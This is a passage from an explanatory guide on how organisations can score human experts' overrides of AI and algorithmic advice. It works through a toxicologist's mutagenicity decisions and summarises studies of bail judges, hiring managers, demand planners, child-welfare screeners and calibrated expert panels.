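| First judgement, before seeing the model | Probably harmless, 15% risk |
| Model's output and version | Statistical positive, rule-based negative, with both version numbers |
| Final decision | Sign off as non-mutagenic |
| Reason | Bulky neighbours shield the flagged group |
| Evidence relied on | Negative Ames test of a relative with the same shielding |
| Result that would prove her wrong | A positive Ames test of the impurity itself |

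She should fill in the first row before she opens the model's report and the rest before anyone learns the outcome, because people who know how a case ended tend to misremember what they expected. The version numbers matter because an override that corrected last year's model may be a mistake with this year's. She also needs to name a result that would prove her wrong, because otherwise nobody can score the decision.

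She needs the same record, perhaps in a shorter form, for cases where she followed the model. Otherwise the company can count the errors she introduced but not the model errors she let through.

### Scoring the overrides

An override helps if the model's advice was wrong and the final decision was right, and it hurts if the reverse is true. For a numerical estimate, the scorer compares how far the model's prediction and the final estimate each were from the actual value. If the model predicted that a vessel would reach 450 °C, the engineer changed the estimate to 470 °C, and the vessel reached 480 °C, her change reduced the error from 30 °C to 10 °C.

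Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions. It reduces to a simple sum:

final accuracy = model's accuracy + share of helpful overrides − share of harmful overrides

In their example, a model is right on seven decisions out of ten. A person who overrides three of the ten could finish with as few as four right answers or as many as ten, depending on which decisions they override. The override rate is 30% in every case, so it doesn't measure the quality of the overrides. The same was true of the overturn rates in impurity review.

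Suppose a company has 60 overrides with known outcomes, of which 38 helped and 22 hurt. A sign test gives p ≈ 0.05, meaning that if overrides were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 75%.

The sign test gives every override equal weight. If every harmful override was a missed hazard that did ten times as much harm as a helpful one did good, the total benefit was 38 and the total harm was 220. With that weighting, 91% of overrides would have to be helpful to break even.

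The price depends on the direction of the override. Clearing a flagged impurity saves a needless test if it is right and lets a mutagen through if it is wrong. Flagging a cleared impurity has the opposite stakes. The same 60 overrides might divide like this, with a missed mutagen again counting as ten needless tests:

| Change | Helped | Hurt | Net benefit, in needless tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspect" to "harmless" | 30 | 10 | 30 − 100 = −70 |
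| "Harmless" to "suspect" | 8 | 12 | 80 − 12 = +68 |

The toxicologist's reassurances were right three times out of four and her warnings only two times out of five, but all the benefit came from the warnings.

The sign test also assumes that the overrides are independent. If 15 of them rest on the same belief about one family of chemicals, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 15.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

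Suppose the models flag 100 impurities. The toxicologist clears 40 of them and holds the other 60 to the strict limit. The company tests the 40 and finds four mutagens, so 36 of her 40 overrides were right. Nobody tests the 60, because the company has already paid to remove them. The log of overrides would therefore look the same whether nearly all of the 60 were mutagens, which would mean she is very good at spotting them, or nearly all were harmless, which would mean she was far too cautious.

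Outcomes are also missing for the compounds a materials chemist crosses off a list and for the defendants a bail judge sends to jail, who have no chance to miss a court date. Guessing at these outcomes settles little. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tried the most and the least favourable assumptions about jailed defendants and found that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than an algorithm, depending on the assumption.

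The cleanest remedy is to test some rejected cases at random. If the company tests 20 of the 60 impurities and 12 prove harmless, then about 36 of the 60 were probably harmless, though the true number could be anywhere from 22 to 49. This suggests that the toxicologist's overrides were good but few. Whether there should have been more depends on the stakes, because clearing all 60 would have avoided about 36 needless restrictions but let through about 24 mutagens.

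The company can save money by testing some kinds of decision more often than others, as long as it weights the results to correct for this. If it tests half of the overrides and a tenth of the agreements, it has to count each override result twice and each agreement result ten times.

Random testing is not always possible. For example, engineers would not build a rejected reactor design to see whether it fails, and courts would not release dangerous defendants at random.

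### Comparing reviewers who get similar cases

Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions by 62 judges in 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

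Judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge each defendant got, and the judges saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released a larger share of defendants than others, and the researchers used that difference to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct by 10%, 12% and 14% of those they release. Extending that trend to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% if a judge released everybody.

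The researchers repeated this for the defendants below each risk score to find what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm alone had released everyone below that score. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so that a judge did not look unskilled merely for being lenient.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

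The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence on release. A toxicologist who becomes stricter after one memorable mistake may be reacting in the same way.

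Some features of this study carry over to technical work. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, as an assessor works from a file, and a department can assign cases by rota so that reviewers get similar ones. But bail hearings lasted under five minutes, the law gave the judges a single measurable goal, and each judge had about 600 cases. Few toxicology departments have enough reviewers to fit a reliable line to their results.

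### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Rejected candidates sometimes get a second chance, which shows what the first decision missed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li used such cases in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), a study of 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and 445 managers could follow or override the rating.

To compare managers fairly, the researchers adjusted for each manager's applicant pool. They counted an exception for every better-rated applicant left unhired when a manager hired someone rated lower, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. For example, a manager with three green and two yellow applicants who hires one of each makes two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for a yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 33%. The average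 in the study was 22%.

Managers whose override rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7% less time. That matters to firms where the typical worker spends several weeks in paid training and leaves after 99 days.

These managers may have had weak green applicants to choose from, so the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. In this group, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance. The data also did not include job offers, so a green who turned down the job looks like one the manager rejected. Such refusals should matter less in groups with enough greens to fill every vacancy, and the main result held in those groups.

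A chemist can run the same check with almost no effort. If another project later tests a compound that she rejected, the result belongs in her record.

### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies that predict demand for their products have the largest collection of scored overrides, because they can compare each forecast with actual sales. Software produces a forecast and a planner may adjust it. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. In a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), Fildes and Goodwin said that planners made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors.

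*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* covers more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Planners' adjustments increased accuracy on average at three of them, but most of the benefit came from large changes, and small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) reports that planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts and were too confident that this would help.

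Large adjustments probably did better because planners made them for a reason, such as a sales promotion that the software had no data on. Making a small adjustment larger without such a reason would probably not help. For technical work, the sensible lesson is to avoid small, unsupported changes. A toxicologist who moves a 12% risk estimate to 10% without new evidence is probably adding noise, and her company could refuse changes that don't cite a source.

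Whether overrides helped also depended on the product. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a car-parts retailer let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profit overall, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. This fits the idea that experts add most where past data is a poor guide. A company that had looked only at total profit would have stopped merchants from overriding the tool even where their overrides helped.

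### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

A software fault made the most encouraging field study possible. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. For some families, the fault replaced real data with zeros, so the workers saw the wrong score.

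De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. A later analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias when workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the report, though they still usually overrode appropriately.

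Nobody can observe the risk to a child directly, so the researchers used a proxy outcome, something measurable that tends to go with that risk. Their proxy was the decision of the social worker who visited the family. In the 11-to-15 group, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. The proxy has two weaknesses. It is another person's judgement, which may rest on the same assumptions as the screener's, and it exists only for families that somebody visited. A toxicology department that used a second reviewer's opinion as its proxy would measure agreement between colleagues as much as accuracy.

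De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still look up the original records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Both conditions also apply to technical assessment, but the second will disappear as new staff arrive. The errors came from wrong inputs to a sound model, as when a QSAR model is given the wrong molecular structure. The study provides little evidence on whether experts notice when a model makes bad predictions from correct inputs.

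### Seeding errors on purpose

An organisation can test a reviewer without waiting for a glitch by seeding errors in the AI's output and counting how many she finds. If she finds 14 of 20, her detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way would take about 80 seeded errors, so it makes sense to spread them over a year or two and pool results from reviewers who do similar work.

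The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors she missed. If she found 21 in the same documents, there were probably about 30 in all, of which she missed about nine. Allowing for the interval, she may have missed between three and 25.

This test works only if the seeds resemble real errors. A misplaced decimal point is easier to find than a missing exposure route, so the person preparing the test should start from mistakes the AI has made before, and should also delete a true finding from the draft to create an omission. That person keeps a list of the seeds and removes them all before the decision takes effect. The test should also count the sound passages that the reviewer wrongly changed, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find all 20 seeds.

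Reviewers should know that seeding happens but not when. They may then check more carefully than they otherwise would, which inflates the measured result but is good for the assessments.

### Does the expert know something the model doesn't?

An expert can lose to a model on accuracy and still have knowledge that it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this:

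1. Pair up cases that look the same to the model.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. In each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 a thousand times.
5. See how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

To test whether an expert uses information the model lacks, an evaluator can randomly swap her decisions between cases that look identical to the model. If she relies only on what the model can see, swapping makes no difference on average. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well as her original ones, she was telling those cases apart.

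The researchers applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard score for deciding who needs a hospital bed is based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. Doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors.

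The doctors' decisions seem to add information, even though that comparison shows no benefit from them. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in only two. Chance would produce this result less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors could have learned from talking to patients, for example, that someone was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

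The toxicologist's company could pair impurities that received the same two predictions. Suppose there are 30 pairs in which she cleared one impurity and flagged the other, and laboratory tests found that exactly one impurity in each pair was a mutagen. If she flagged the mutagen in 22 of them, choosing at random which impurity to flag would do at least that well only about eight times in a thousand.

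Passing the test doesn't mean that her overrides help, because she may have real knowledge and still use it badly. The hospital result also depended on only 44 of the 1,000 pairs. If the paired impurities share a prediction but differ in structure, she may be using something that a better model could learn from the same drawings. Pairs that match on every input would rule that out, but with hundreds of descriptors, almost no pairs do.

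The test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. That holds for an Ames test, whose result doesn't depend on the decision, but not for an engineer who strengthens a tank because she thinks it will fail. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the method to such cases by studying college advisers, whose help is meant to change how students do. It looks for a link between advisers' actions and students' later results that the colleges' records cannot explain. Such a link is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that advisers target their help skilfully.

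### Weighting experts by their scores

When a panel supplies ranges instead of yes-or-no decisions, an organisation can weight each member by past performance. Roger Cooke set out the standard way to do this in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The organiser asks the experts questions from their field whose answers they don't know but the organiser does, or soon will. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

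These three values create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1. The organiser measures the departure from this with

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* the share of answers that fell in a bin and *p* the share that should have. A chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom turns the result into a calibration score, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

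A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. The weight is the product of the two:

| Expert | Answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information (narrowness) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 71% |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 29% |
| C | 5, 6, 5, 4 | 0.0009 | 2.0 | 0.1% |

Expert C sounds the most precise, but nine of the 20 answers fell outside C's ranges when only two should have, so C gets almost no weight. The method usually also gives no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score. An organisation can add its AI model to the panel and use the same questions to set the model's weight.

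The quality of the weights depends on the questions, since an expert who knows river levels well may know little about pumps. Moving just two or three answers from one bin to another can also shift much of the weight between A and B, so the result is worth recomputing with each question left out in turn.

### Measures that ignore the outcome

Many evaluations of AI advice measure reliance, meaning how far people follow the advice, rather than the outcome. The simplest measure is the agreement rate. Another is the weight of advice, which is how far a person's answer moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If a toxicologist changes her estimate from 30% to 24% after seeing the model's 12%, the weight is 0.33. Whether that is too much or too little reliance depends on whether the model was right.

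Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, studied 330 clinicians who made over 15,000 decisions about heart traces, scans and other images. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely. With MRI scans, clinicians kept their own first answers so often that they lost some of the possible benefit.

The better measures they list require both the person's first judgement and the outcome. One is how often she switched to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. The other is how often she kept her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. If she switched in 40 of 50 cases of the first kind and held firm in 8 of 20 of the second, she gained 40 right answers from the advice and lost 12. Her weakness is giving in too easily, which neither her agreement rate nor her final accuracy would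 show.

Schoeffer and colleagues give a reason to measure accuracy and reliance separately. If explanations raise accuracy, people may have become better at spotting the model's errors, or they may have begun to follow a good model more often. Following the model more often will lower accuracy on cases it handles badly.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that accepting or rejecting an output is often a poor description of how clinicians use AI. They may adopt part of a recommendation, or use an explanation to justify a decision to colleagues. Even a wrong diagnosis from the AI can prompt a useful test. Similarly, a false alarm can lead a toxicologist to a real impurity, and a tally of right and wrong overrides would miss this. The "reason" entry in her record can capture some of it if somebody reads it.

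Accuracy also leaves out the time spent settling disagreements. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the expert, and that settling a contradiction takes effort. Suppose experts disagree with the model on 220 of 1,000 impurities, each disagreement takes two hours to settle, and the work yields 13 more right answers than the model alone would have given. That is about 34 hours per additional right answer, which is reasonable for a mutagen in a daily tablet but excessive for a spelling rule in a licence application.

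### Changing who decides

A company should decide how it will act on the results before it sees them. For example, it might commit to reviewing any type of override after 50 scored cases, using a cost ratio set by someone other than the reviewers.

The analysis should compare types of case before it compares reviewers. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but generally couldn't reliably identify which ones. With less data, it is easy to mistake luck for skill. If 20 reviewers each make ten overrides by flipping a coin, there is a two in three chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right, which would be no reason to give that person more authority.

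Where a type of override helps, experts should keep the power to make it, and someone should find out why it helps. If toxicologists keep correcting the model on chemicals that break down in water, its developers may be able to add that knowledge to the model. If they do, the experts' advantage on those chemicals will shrink, so the count of how often overrides help has to start again with the new version.

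If a type of override does harm, the mildest remedy is to train reviewers on the recorded cases. Stronger remedies, in increasing order of severity, are a second reviewer, a compulsory test and the loss of the power to override. It is better not to tie pay or promotion to override results, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on her success rate will override only when she is certain and will stop recording her doubts.

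The company might let the toxicologist with 60 overrides keep changing "harmless" to "suspect" freely, since those changes had a net benefit of 68 even though most were wrong. Before clearing a flagged impurity, she would have to order an Ames test. That rule would have caught the ten mutagens she let through, but it would also have required 30 tests on harmless chemicals. Each test would add a known outcome to her record, and if nearly all of her next 50 clearances prove right, the company can drop the test requirement.
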